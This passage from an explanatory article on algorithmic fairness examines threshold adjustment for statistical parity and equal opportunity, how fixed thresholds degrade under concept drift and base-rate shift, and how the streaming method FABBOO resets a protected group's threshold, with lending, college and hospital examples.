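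With $\delta = 0.05$, the remaining term is 27 points for a group of 30 and 2.7 points for a group of 3,000, so the combined margin is about 30 points. Hou and Zhang's procedure requires $\alpha$ to be at least twice the margin, so the smallest gap the lender could promise is 59 points. If both groups had 3,000 records, that gap would be about 11 points. These are worst cases, and the actual gap would usually be much smaller.

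Better algorithms can't do much about this. Hou and Zhang prove that when $\alpha$ is small compared with the sampling error, any method that meets the guarantee must lose a fixed amount of accuracy on some distributions. The realistic options are to collect more records from the small group, accept a looser guarantee, or merge the group with another and stop tracking its results separately.

### Parity with a 40% default rate for everyone

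In Narla's loan data from the company Lending Club, a threshold that passed the parity test still led to poor decisions. A positive prediction means default, and the groups are income quartiles of borrowers. Before the adjustment, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often in the lowest quartile as in the highest, although the actual default rates differed by a factor of only 1.4. After the adjustment, the ratio of predicted defaults was 0.97, close to parity.

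The model reached parity by raising the share of borrowers it predicted would default from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, although 20% of borrowers actually default. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would turn away about 40% of applicants. For the farm loans, predicted defaults rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, while the actual rate was 5%.

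The parity requirement may not be the main cause. The original models flagged a borrower whose chance of default was above one half. ThresholdOptimizer, as Narla configured it, maximized balanced accuracy instead. If a share $b$ of borrowers default, flagging someone with default probability $p$ raises the true positive rate in proportion to $p/b$ and lowers the true negative rate in proportion to $(1-p)/(1-b)$. Flagging therefore pays whenever

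$$\frac{p}{b} > \frac{1-p}{1-b}, \quad\text{that is, whenever } p > b.$$

With a 20% default rate, the cut-off drops from 50% to 20% before any adjustment for fairness. Many more borrowers have a default probability above 20% than above 50%, so the lower cut-off probably explains most of the jump.

Narla acknowledges that the evaluation introduced the balanced accuracy objective and the parity requirement together, and didn't test a model tuned for balanced accuracy with no parity requirement, which would have separated their effects. The accuracy figures have the same problem. On the law school data, one model lost 16 percentage points of accuracy, and an unknown part of that loss comes from the change of objective. The new objective may also explain why the tool widened gaps that were already small. When a model flags at most 2% of any group, the gap can't exceed 2 points, but flagging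 many more people allows a larger one.

### Moving errors between students

The adjustments can also shift mistakes from one group to another. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied early warning systems, which colleges use to identify students at risk of dropping out. Colleges usually buy these systems from vendors and can change only the outputs, which is the situation post-processing is meant for. The researchers used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to build a stand-in for the vendor's model, then tested six methods of correcting its outputs on 42,138 students. They can't confirm that the stand-in makes the same predictions as the real system, so the exact figures may not carry over.

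A positive prediction here means the student is predicted to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student who never appears on an adviser's list. The table shows selected results for domestic and international students.

| Rule | Predicted to succeed: domestic | Predicted to succeed: international | Struggling students missed: domestic | Struggling students missed: international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
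| No correction | 76% | 92% | 44% | 56% |
| Reject option | 71% | 92% | 38% | 58% |
| Bias mitigation | 76% | 96% | 44% | 77% |
| Separate thresholds, 50% target | 47% | 44% | 16% | 9% |

The method in the last row is the closest to plain threshold adjustment. It sets a threshold for each group so that about half of the group's members are predicted to succeed. It achieved near-parity and missed few struggling students, but only by flagging about half of the college's students. McConvey and colleagues estimate that a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would then have to assign 100 students to each adviser in the first weeks of term. Advisers at this college can reach perhaps 8% to 25% of students.

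The researchers chose the 50% target, however. About 82% of all students were predicted to succeed before any correction, and a common target of 82% would have given the same parity while flagging only about 18% of each group. As with the loan data, most of the harm came from a poorly chosen acceptance rate.

When McConvey and colleagues required the bias-score method of Chen and colleagues to keep true positive rates within 5 points across genders, it changed 4,842 predictions, nearly all to predictions of success. The share of struggling students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. Before the correction, the true positive rates for women and men were 3.5 points apart, already within the limit. The third gender category, which combined non-binary students with those whose gender was unrecorded, had 42 students in the test data, and the model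 had identified 12 of the 18 who went on to succeed. Trying to close a gap measured on those 18 students probably caused thousands of changes to other students' predictions.

The reject-option and bias-mitigation methods both require specifying which group is disadvantaged, and McConvey and colleagues' versions treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students are the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students, so both methods widened the gap between the groups. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and 77% of the struggling students in that group went unnoticed.

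This was a mistake in the implementation, and for the reject option it was easy to correct. When the researchers named the group with the lower success predictions as the disadvantaged one, the gap between the groups fell from 16 points to 9, although the share of struggling domestic students whom the system missed rose from 44% to 50%. With the same change, bias mitigation altered no predictions, because the researchers had built its correction around a numerical minority.

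McConvey and colleagues caution that the second rule is also only a stand-in for a judgement about who is disadvantaged. A student predicted to succeed avoids the stigma of being flagged but also misses out on help. The uncorrected model missed 56% of struggling international students and 44% of struggling domestic ones. A college that mainly wanted to reach struggling students could reasonably treat international students as the disadvantaged group and lower their rate of success predictions, the opposite of what both methods did.

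## Why a fixed threshold stops working in a data stream

The lenders and colleges in the examples so far fitted their thresholds to a finished set of records. In many real systems, new records keep arriving. A lender, for example, has to decide each loan application before seeing the next. Researchers call such an unending sequence a data stream, and the learner usually cannot store or revisit all of it.

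### Predict first, then learn

Iosifidis, Zhang and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams*, describe the usual way to train and test a model on a stream. Two of them also designed the ensemble method FAE. For each case:

1. The current model, $f_{t-1}$, predicts the outcome.
2. The true outcome becomes known.
3. The learner uses that outcome to update the model to $f_t$, which predicts the next case.

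In the test-then-train protocol, also called prequential evaluation, each case is used first to test the model and then to train it, so no separate test set is needed.

Step 2 is optimistic, because a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was good and never learns it for the people it turned away. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, point out that the true outcomes always arrive after the predictions, since otherwise there would be nothing to predict. They also dispute the common claim that a stream rules out storing past data. A bank with a few thousand applications a day can easily keep them all, so storage is a minor problem for many lenders.

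### What the offline search takes for granted

SDB's threshold search works if the lender can go back through all past cases, the model that scored them will also score the next applicant, and future applicants resemble past ones.

The second condition fails as soon as the model learns. Suppose the protected group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and a threshold of 0.367 accepts 54% of them. If an update raises all of the group's scores by 0.05, the same threshold accepts 60%, although the applicants haven't changed. The lender could rescore every stored case with the new model and search for a new threshold, but it would have to do this after every update, with more cases to rescore each time.

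Unlimited storage and computing power wouldn't make the third condition hold. A threshold fitted to the whole history balances the groups as they were on average over that history, which may not be how they are now. Iosifidis and colleagues give this as a reason to ignore old cases when setting the boundary, even if a learner could keep them.

When positive outcomes are rare, a model can again look fair by accepting almost nobody, which is the problem FAE was built to avoid. Iosifidis and colleagues tested several learners on 311,367 New York police records, where the positive outcome was a felony, about one case in five. One learner, a decision tree that takes fairness into account when choosing its splits, had a statistical parity gap of only 0.07 percentage points, but it found just 0.37% of the felonies. Its balanced accuracy was 50.1%, barely better than never predicting a felony.

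FAE rebalances the training data once, but the outcome that is rare can change in a stream. Wang, Saxena and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams*, give the example of patients with fever and cough in early 2020. Most had flu and a few had Covid-19, but Covid-19 later became the more common diagnosis. A learner that still boosted Covid-19 cases would then make the imbalance worse.

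### What can drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of features and outcomes, $P_t(X,Y)$. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the distribution changes and how fast. The kind of fairness a fixed threshold loses depends on which part changes. The table assumes that the model and thresholds stay the same and that the scores were accurate at the start.

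| What changes in a group | Lending example | Acceptance rate | True and false positive rates | Meaning of a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of features, $P(X)$ | More young applicants, who repay as young people always did | Moves | Usually move | Stays |
| The base rate, $P(Y)$ | More defaulters, who look like earlier defaulters | Moves | Stay | Changes |
| The link, $P(Y \mid X)$ | The same kinds of applicant, but they default more often | Stays | Usually move | Changes |

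In the last row, statistical parity survives, but equal opportunity can fail. A fixed model gives the same features the same score, so if the applicants look the same, the lender accepts the same share of them. A change in the link is also the hardest to notice, because the applications don't reveal it. Cerqueira and colleagues note that detecting it typically requires true outcomes, whereas a change in the features can be detected without them. Real changes often fit several rows at once. For example, a rise in defaults also brings in more people with the features of defaulters.

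Drift can be sudden, gradual or incremental. In gradual drift, the old and new populations overlap for a while, with more and more cases coming from the new one. In incremental drift, one population changes continuously. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) adds recurring drift, in which an earlier population returns. After a sudden change, a threshold is wrong immediately, but the lender can refit it as soon as enough new cases arrive. Under incremental drift, a refitted threshold is always slightly out of date. Under recurring drift, a threshold the lender has discarded may become correct again.

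Read and Žliobaitė use "drift" only for changes nobody could foresee. If applicants differ every December, that is not drift, and the model should account for the season. Read and Žliobaitė also observe that the research literature contains very little evidence on which kinds of drift occur in practice.

### When only base rates move

The theory is most exact for changes in base rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies the case where each group's base rate changes by a different amount, but the distribution of features among repayers and among defaulters in each group stays the same.

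Under that assumption, the score distributions of a group's repayers and defaulters stay the same after the change, and so does the share of each above any fixed threshold. Thresholds that satisfied equal opportunity, predictive equality or equalized odds before the change therefore still do so without adjustment.

Statistical parity doesn't survive, because a group's acceptance rate is an average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by the base rate. Suppose that two groups both have a base rate of 0.5, a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and that the protected group's base rate then falls to 0.3. Its acceptance rate goes from

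$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.50 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38.$$

The other group's rate is still 50%, so a 12-point gap has opened although the thresholds have not changed. Accepted members of the protected group also now repay 63% of the time, down from 80%.

The acceptance rate changes by the change in the base rate times the difference between the true and false positive rates, here $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, or 12 points. The acceptance rate therefore drifts more for more accurate classifiers. With true and false positive rates of 0.95 and 0.05, the same fall in the base rate would open an 18-point gap. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can keep parity through such a change only if this product is the same for both groups. If the other group's true and false positive rates were 0.4 apart, its base rate would have to fall by 30 points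 to match the 12-point drop.

In a simulation of two groups, the error-rate gap (the sum of the true positive and false positive gaps) stayed at about 0.03 as the base rates varied. The parity gap ranged from near zero to more than 0.2.

### Resetting thresholds without knowing the outcomes

Asiaee and Aryan also give a procedure for restoring parity that needs old cases with known outcomes, but only the features and group membership of new ones.

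**Step 1: train on the old data.** The lender fits a model with calibrated scores and records each group's base rate.

**Step 2: estimate the new base rates.** In the worked example, the lender sees the protected group's acceptance rate fall to 38%. It knows the group's true and false positive rates from the old data and assumes that they still hold, so it can run the acceptance formula backwards:

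$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{q_{\text{new}} - FPR}{TPR - FPR} = \frac{0.38 - 0.20}{0.80 - 0.20} = 0.30.$$

This is a simple case of a method by Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The general version, described in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), inverts the confusion matrix, a table of predicted against true outcomes. It works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier, provided the matrix can be inverted, which here requires the true and false positive rates to differ. If they differ only slightly, small errors grow. When the two rates are 0.1 apart, an error of 1 percentage point in the acceptance rate leads to an error of 10 points in the estimated base rate.

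The second method Asiaee and Aryan tried, expectation–maximization, starts with the old base rate as its estimate. It corrects every new score as in step 3, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats these two steps until the estimate settles. This method depends more heavily on well-calibrated scores.

**Step 3: correct the scores.** A score $p$ becomes

$$p' = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)},$$

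where $w_1$ is the new base rate divided by the old one, and $w_0$ is the same ratio for defaults. In the example $w_1 = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ and $w_0 = 0.7/0.5 = 1.4$. An old score of 0.5 now means a 30% chance of repayment, and an applicant needs an old score of 0.7 to have an even chance.

**Step 4 resets the thresholds.** The algorithm tries a range of acceptance rates. For each rate, it finds the threshold that gives each group that rate, then estimates the total error from the new base rates and the old true and false positive rates. It keeps the rate with the lowest estimated error among those that meet the fairness tolerance.

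Asiaee and Aryan tested this on simulated data in which the two groups' base rates, 0.3 and 0.5, swapped. They averaged the results over 10 runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 |
| New thresholds, scores not corrected | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| New thresholds, scores corrected (expectation–maximization) | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 |
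| New thresholds, chosen with known outcomes | 81.8% | 0.037 | 0.104 |

Correcting the scores lowered the parity gap by only 0.003, much less than the variation between runs. The correction had little effect because it never changes the order of people within a group. For any acceptance rate, the lender accepts the same people with or without it, so it can help only in choosing which acceptance rate to aim for. A lender that cares only about parity could skip the base rates and refit its thresholds to recent scores. In the simulations, refitting needed roughly 500 recent cases per group to bring the gap below 0.05.

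The table also shows that choosing parity raised the error-rate gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. The small starting gap suggests that the unadjusted model never had parity thresholds. If so, its parity gap of 0.106 does not measure how far a fitted threshold had decayed.

Asiaee and Aryan resampled the Census income data to change the base rates for men and women. With base rates of 15% and 40%, the procedure cut the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. With rates of 20% and 25%, the gap fell from 0.149 to 0.004, and accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 85.0%.

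Resampling within each group and outcome makes the key assumption true by design. Lipton and colleagues had medicine in mind, where diseases cause symptoms and the symptoms stay the same when a disease becomes more common. Asiaee and Aryan include credit risk among their examples, but there the outcome is partly caused by features such as income. Losing a job lowers someone's income and can then lead to a default, so the defaulters in a recession may not look like earlier ones.

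### Ten years of surgical patients

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested fixed thresholds on data from 1.74 million operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission or pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, chose one threshold per model for all patients, and checked the results every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

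The gaps in accuracy and specificity (the true negative rate) between women and men widened in all three models. In the pneumonia model, both measures fell for Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Changing base rates can't fully explain this, because they alone would have left specificity within each group the same, and the overall rates of death and pneumonia were fairly steady anyway. The features, their relationship to the outcome, or both must also have changed, so equal error rates are less durable in practice than the theorem might suggest.

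Davis and colleagues also tested a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever a monitoring program detected that its probabilities were becoming less accurate for patients as a whole. They recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Recalibration brought the sex gaps in accuracy and specificity nearly back to their starting levels for readmission and partway back for death, but not at all for pneumonia. It improved the pneumonia model for both races without closing the racial gap.

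In one case, updating the pneumonia model undid an accidental gain in fairness. The model's probabilities had become less accurate for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Recalibration helped men more and widened the gap again. About 91% of the operations were on men, so an update aimed at the average patient mostly benefits men.

The study is exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, and they didn't try separate thresholds for each group. It does show that each group's results still need checking after a model is updated.

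### Recent decisions or all decisions

A lender that keeps refitting its thresholds must also choose whether to balance only its recent decisions across groups or all its decisions since the stream began. Iosifidis and colleagues call the second option cumulative fairness.

Iosifidis and colleagues favour the cumulative view because small gaps can build up. If a lender has 500 protected applicants a week and accepts them at a rate 2 percentage points below parity, it refuses 10 more of them each week than it would at parity. That is easy to miss in one week's figures, but it comes to 520 loans a year. The effects on a person can build up too. They cite a US National Research Council report that found that small wage gaps between Black and White graduates at first hiring grew over the years.

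Decisions can have perfect parity in every period and still show a gap when the periods are combined. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example, shown here with 100 decisions in each period. In the first period, one applicant comes from group A and 99 from group B, and the lender rejects everyone. In the second, 99 come from A and one from B, and the lender accepts everyone. Both groups have the same acceptance rate within each period, but over both periods the lender has accepted 99% of group A and 1% of group B.

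A milder version could easily happen. Suppose a lender accepts 20% of both groups in a tight month and 60% of both in a generous one. If 800 of its 1,000 protected applicants apply in the tight month and 800 of its 1,000 other applicants apply in the generous one, the overall acceptance rates are 28% for protected applicants and 52% for the others. Cano and colleagues prove that this gap can't occur if the groups are the same size within each period. The groups were never the same size in their tests, but balancing each period separately kept the overall parity gap within the limit in about 96% of runs.

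The cumulative view, however, reacts slowly. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) note in *Algorithmic Fairness* that the $t$-th decision can move a running average by at most $1/t$. Suppose a lender has accepted 50% of both groups over 9,000 applicants from each, and then the protected group's acceptance rate drops to 38%, as in the earlier example. After another 1,000 applicants from each group, the cumulative gap is only 1.2 points, although the current gap is 12 points.

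A lender can also satisfy a cumulative rule by overcorrecting. If it accepted 40% of the protected group and 50% of everyone else last year, it can reach cumulative parity by accepting 60% of the protected group and 50% of everyone else this year, provided each group has the same number of applicants in both years. Most of the people who benefit this year are not the ones it turned away last year, and it accepts this year's other applicants at a rate 10 points lower than the protected group's.

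Iosifidis and colleagues report that correcting only the latest 1,000 cases left larger cumulative gaps than correcting the whole history. But they scored both approaches by cumulative fairness, which favours correcting the whole history, so the comparison can't show which period should count. Sometimes a regulator sets the period by reviewing decisions every quarter or year.

Judging only recent decisions brings back the problem of small samples. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of an employer who has seen three candidates from each group and hired one from the first and two from the second. The gap is 33 points, but it means almost nothing after six decisions. By the rule of thumb for sampling error, the acceptance rate in a window with 100 protected applicants can differ from their true rate by about 10 points, nearly as much as the 12-point fall the lender needs to detect.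 With 1,000 applicants the likely error shrinks to about 3 points, but the window takes ten times as long to fill with cases from the new population.

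## Moving the boundary as each case arrives

A lender that receives applications in a stream needs to keep its threshold up to date without searching the whole record after every decision. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2020) adapted the shifted decision boundary of Fish, Kun and Lelkes to this setting in *FABBOO* (online fairness and class imbalance-aware boosting). FABBOO counts all past decisions to find how many more acceptances the protected group needs to reach parity, then uses the scores of more recent cases to set that group's threshold, $\theta$. The 2021 paper on cumulative fairness by Iosifidis and colleagues extends the method.

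### One application, step by step

FABBOO handles each loan application as follows.

1. An ensemble of 20 decision trees gives the applicant a score from 0 to 1.
2. The lender accepts an applicant from outside the protected group at 0.5 or above, and a member of the group at $\theta$ or above. At the start $\theta$ is 0.5.
3. The true outcome becomes known.
4. FABBOO updates its counts of applicants and acceptances in each group.
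5. It updates an index of how unbalanced the outcomes are.
6. It trains the 20 trees on the case one after another, with weights that depend on the index and on how well the earlier trees did.
7. If the applicant belongs to the protected group and the outcome was positive, the case enters a sliding window of the latest 2,000 such cases.
8. If the cumulative gap between the groups exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$, FABBOO calculates the shortfall $n$ and resets $\theta$.

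The trees can grow from a stream and replace a branch when its predictions get worse. They adapt continuously, without waiting for a separate program to detect drift.

### Giving the rarer outcome more weight

AdaBoost goes through the whole training set once per round, which a stream doesn't allow. Each tree has to learn from a case when it arrives, and the algorithm has to fix the weight of that case before it has seen the later ones. Chen, Lin and Lu (2012), in *An Online Boosting Algorithm with Theoretical Justifications*, designed the booster that FABBOO builds on, called OSBoost. Every case reaches the first tree with a weight of 1. After tree $i$ has learned from it, the algorithm updates a running total

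$$q_i = q_{i-1} + y\,h_i(x) - \frac{\gamma}{2+\gamma},$$

where $y$ is the true outcome (+1 or −1), $h_i(x)$ is the tree's vote between −1 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a small number that reflects how far each tree should beat guessing. The next tree receives the case with weight

$$w_{i+1} = \min\{(1-\gamma)^{q_i/2},\,1\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the value Iosifidis and Ntoutsi used, a case that the first ten trees all classify correctly reaches the eleventh with a weight of about 0.61, while a case they all misclassify keeps its weight of 1.

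OSBoost does nothing about class imbalance, so FABBOO adds an index. It estimates the share of positive outcomes, $W^+$, with a fading average:

$$W^+_t = \lambda W^+_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\cdot[1 \text{ if case } t \text{ is positive, otherwise } 0].$$

It does the same for the negative share, $W^-$, and the index is $\mathrm{OCIS} = W^+ - W^-$. The algorithm then divides the weight of a positive case by $1+\mathrm{OCIS}$ and that of a negative case by $1-\mathrm{OCIS}$. Since the two shares add up to 1, these divisors equal $2W^+$ and $2W^-$, so each case counts in inverse proportion to how common its outcome is, and both outcomes have the same total weight. If 10% of outcomes are positive, the index is −0.8, and a positive case counts five times as much as before and a negative case 0.56 times as much.

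The 2020 version raised the weights of the rarer outcome but did not change those of the more common one. In the same stream, this would have given positive cases about 36% of the total weight. In both versions the first tree always trains with a weight of 1, so the correction begins with the second tree.

By giving the two classes equal total weight, the reweighting also lowers the effective cut-off to the base rate, as the balanced accuracy objective did in the Lending Club data. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to roughly a 10% chance of a positive outcome in this stream, and FABBOO accepts more people in both groups before it makes any correction for fairness.

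Iosifidis and colleagues describe the index as covering the whole history of the stream, but at their setting of $\lambda = 0.9$ older cases quickly lose their influence. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the memory of such an average as $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 10 cases here. This short memory fits the purpose of the original measure, which, according to *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (Wang, Minku and Yao, 2017), should reflect the current state of the data so that a learner can identify which outcome is rare now.

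Ten cases are very few for estimating the rate of a rare outcome. FABBOO also updates the index before it sets the weight, so an arriving positive case first adds 0.1 to $W^+$, which limits the increase in its weight to fivefold. In the stream with 10% positive outcomes, the average increase is about threefold instead of the fivefold needed for equal weight. If only 1% of outcomes were positive, equal weight would need a fiftyfold increase, which the formula cannot give.

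OSBoost is guaranteed to have low error if each tree does slightly better than guessing, but the proof requires every weight to be between 0 and 1. FABBOO's weights can reach 5, so the existing proof doesn't apply to it.

### Counting every decision

The cumulative version of statistical parity compares the groups' acceptance rates since the stream began. Let $N_0$ be the number of applicants so far from outside the protected group and $A_0$ the number of them accepted, with $N_1$ and $A_1$ for the protected group. Then

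$$\text{cumulative parity gap} = \frac{A_0}{N_0 + l} - \frac{A_1}{N_1 + l},$$

where $l$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero at the start. The gap is positive when the protected group is behind. Each decision enters the count as the lender made it, with the model and threshold of that moment, so FABBOO never has to rescore old cases. Four counters are enough, however long the stream runs.

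For equal opportunity, the counters include only people with positive outcomes. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the numbers of such people in each group and $TP_0$ and $TP_1$ the numbers of them accepted, the gap is

$$\frac{TP_0}{P_0 + l} - \frac{TP_1}{P_1 + l}.$$

The 2021 version adds predictive equality, which applies the same formula to people whose outcomes were negative, using the number of them the lender refused.

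Iosifidis and colleagues set the tolerance $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, a hundredth of a percentage point. FABBOO checks the gap between the groups from the first case onwards, when the gap still means little. *Towards Responsible AI* describes a rule that requires the rates to be close only at the end of each block of a fixed number of decisions.

### How many acceptances are missing

FABBOO next asks how many more members of the protected group the lender would have had to accept for the two rates to match. Leaving out $l$, parity with $n$ extra acceptances means

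$$\frac{A_1 + n}{N_1} = \frac{A_0}{N_0}, \quad\text{so}\quad n = N_1\cdot\frac{A_0}{N_0} - A_1.$$

The first term is the number of acceptances the group would have had at the other group's rate, and the second is the number it actually had. FABBOO rounds the result down to a whole number.

Suppose the lender has accepted 400 of 1,000 applicants from outside the protected group and 150 of 500 from inside it. The rates are 40% and 30%, and

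$$n = 500 \times 0.4 - 150 = 50.$$

The same steps for equal opportunity give

$$n = P_1\cdot\frac{TP_0}{P_0} - TP_1,$$

which is the formula that FAE applies to a fixed dataset. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 other applicants would repay and the lender accepted 350 of them, while 200 of the 500 protected applicants would repay and it accepted 110. The true positive rates are 70% and 55%, and $n = 200 \times 0.7 - 110 = 30$.

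Predictive equality requires a correction in the opposite direction. Among applicants who would default, the lender refused 450 of the 500 outside the protected group, or 90%, but only 260 of the 300 within it. The formula gives $300 \times 0.9 - 260 = 10$, so the lender should have refused ten more members of the protected group. For the same 1,500 decisions, the correction is therefore 50 more acceptances, 30 more acceptances or 10 more refusals, depending on the measure.

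### From a number to a threshold

Offline, SDB moves the boundary past one rejected person after another until the rates match. FABBOO replaces that search with a single lookup. It takes the protected-group members in the window whom the classifier rejected despite their positive outcomes, sorts them from highest score to lowest, and sets the new $\theta$ to the score of the $n$-th person.

In the example, the lender rejected 90 protected applicants who would have repaid. If the highest of their scores is 0.49 and the 50th highest is 0.38, $\theta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.38. The next protected applicant with a score of 0.41 gets a loan, while an applicant outside the group with the same score does not.

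For equal opportunity, the list and the count match because both include only people who would repay. They don't match for statistical parity, because the 50 missing acceptances could go to anyone in the group, but the list leaves out the defaulters. Lowering the threshold to 0.38 also accepts the defaulters who score above it. If the newly accepted applicants included three defaulters for every two repayers, applying the new threshold to the original 500 applicants would have added 125 acceptances instead of 50, raising the group's rate to 55% instead of 40%.

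FABBOO's parity correction also depends on the classifier making mistakes. Suppose 60% of the other 1,000 applicants and 46% of the 500 protected ones repay, and the classifier predicts this perfectly. The lender is 70 acceptances short of parity, but it has wrongly rejected nobody, so FABBOO's list of wrongly rejected applicants is empty and there is no score from which to set a new boundary. Sorting all the rejected members of the group, as SDB does, would avoid both problems.

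### When the window is too short

Early in a stream, the list may contain fewer than $n$ people. FABBOO then sets $\theta$ to the highest score on the list, which moves it as little as possible. If the lender is 50 acceptances short but the list has only 49 people, $\theta$ goes to about 0.49 and hardly anyone's outcome changes.

This is cautious, but it makes the threshold jump. When the 50th person joins the list, the 50th-highest score is the lowest one there. If the scores run from 0.49 down to 0.12, $\theta$ drops from 0.49 to 0.12 after a single case. A list that is barely long enough gives the largest correction but the least evidence for a threshold that low. At the start, with $n=1$ and one person on the list, that person's score sets the threshold for the whole group.

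### Past decisions stand

Lowering $\theta$ to 0.38 does not change the decisions for people the lender has already refused. To reach cumulative parity, the lender has to make up the 50 missing acceptances among later applicants. Suppose another 500 protected applicants arrive and the lender goes on accepting 40% of everyone else. The group will then have 1,000 applicants and need 400 acceptances. It already has 150, so the lender must accept 250 of the 500 new applicants, or 50%.

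To make up a shortfall of $n$ acceptances over the next $m$ protected applicants, the lender must accept a share $r + n/m$ of them, where $r$ is the other group's acceptance rate.

| Protected applicants in the repayment period | Acceptances needed | Acceptance rate | Rate for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 40% |
| 250 | 150 | 60% | 40% |
| 500 | 250 | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 45% | 40% |
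| 5,000 | 2,050 | 41% | 40% |

With fewer than 84 applicants, parity is out of reach even if the lender accepts all of them.

A threshold that only raised the protected group's acceptance rate to 40% from now on would never make up the shortfall. After 500 more applicants, the group would have 350 acceptances out of 1,000, and $n$ would still be 50. The cumulative gap would shrink only because those 50 people would be a smaller share of all the group's applicants. It would be 5 points at 1,000 total applicants and 1 point at 5,000, and it would not fall to the tolerance of 0.0001 until 500,000.

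The mismatch in the parity list helps close the shortfall, because the new threshold also accepts defaulters and so raises the group's rate above 40%. As the shortfall shrinks, $n$ falls, $\theta$ moves back up the list, and the correction weakens. For equal opportunity, the list matches the count, so the rate doesn't overshoot and FABBOO tends to hold a shortfall steady instead of closing it. This may be one reason its equal opportunity gaps were larger than its parity gaps in tests.

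### A count from the whole history, scores from a window

FABBOO's three records go back different distances.

| Record | What it holds | How far back it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Class-imbalance index | Fading average of outcomes | About 10 cases |
| Parity counters | All decisions, counted equally | Start of the stream |
| Score window | Latest 2,000 protected-group members with positive outcomes | Depends on how rare they are |

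The window lets the threshold follow changes in the population, but the counters include every past case. The shortfall $n$ may therefore have built up over years, while the list FABBOO uses to fill it holds at most 2,000 people. If the protected group has had 100,000 applicants and is 2.5 percentage points behind, $n$ is 2,500 and the list has no 2,500th score. The rule for short windows, which Iosifidis and Ntoutsi wrote for the early stream, would then leave the threshold almost unchanged even though the shortfall is large. This is unlikely if FABBOO has been correcting the gap since the first case, but a lender that adopted it later and counted its old decisions could have this problem from the start.

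The window may also reach back further than its name suggests, because it holds only protected-group members with positive outcomes. If a third of applicants belong to the group and a tenth of those have positive outcomes, one case in 30 enters, and 2,000 entries cover about 60,000 applications. In the version of the Census data that Iosifidis and colleagues used, only about 1,600 women earn more than $50,000. A 2,000-entry window therefore never fills or drops anyone, so the threshold depends on the whole history.

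Once $\theta$ has moved, "wrongly rejected" can mean two things. A repayer who scored 0.41 is below the ordinary boundary of 0.5, but FABBOO accepted this person at the adjusted one. If the list includes only people whom the lender refused, everyone who joins it scores below the current $\theta$. When the older entries at the top expire, the 50th score drops, even if $n$ stays the same. If the list includes every repayer who scored below 0.5, it grows longer and the 50th score climbs back towards 0.5. The two interpretations therefore move the threshold in opposite directions, and Iosifidis and colleagues don't specify which they mean. They also don't specify whether the window keeps each person's original score or recalculates it as the trees change.

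### One threshold, moving one way

FABBOO moves the boundary only for the group labelled as protected, and for statistical parity and equal opportunity it can only lower that boundary. It inherits both limits from SDB. Like SDB, it makes more errors than moving both groups' thresholds would, and it accepts more cases overall. Cano and colleagues describe a program that monitors a classifier's decisions in real time and could set a separate threshold for each group to balance their acceptance rates.

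FABBOO corrects the threshold only when the protected group is behind by more than $\varepsilon$. If the group moves ahead, perhaps because its members' features improve, the gap turns negative and FABBOO does nothing. The same happens if the wrong group is labeled as protected at the start, as probably happened with SDB on the bank data.

Iosifidis and colleagues call this situation reverse discrimination. They report that FABBOO avoided it in their experiments, and they leave to future work a version that adjusts the other group's threshold. The class-imbalance index already allows for a reversal between outcomes, since either can become the rarer one, but there is no equivalent for the groups.

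### Outcomes and group membership on time

FABBOO follows the test-then-train protocol, which assumes that outcomes arrive immediately. Awad and Sengar (2026) call this assumption "rarely satisfied in deployment" in *When Does Oversampling Help?*. When outcomes are delayed, the counters for statistical parity stay current because they need only decisions, but the trees, the class-imbalance index, the score window and the counters for the error-rate measures fall behind because they need outcomes. If a lender has 500 protected applicants a week and waits two years to learn whether a loan was good, $n$ is up to date, but the list that sets $\theta$ is missing the latest 52,000 protected applicants. Awad and Sengar also warn that under delay, creating extra examples of a rare outcome can reinforce an outdated boundary, because the examples come from old data. Reweighting cases with late outcomes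 carries a similar risk.

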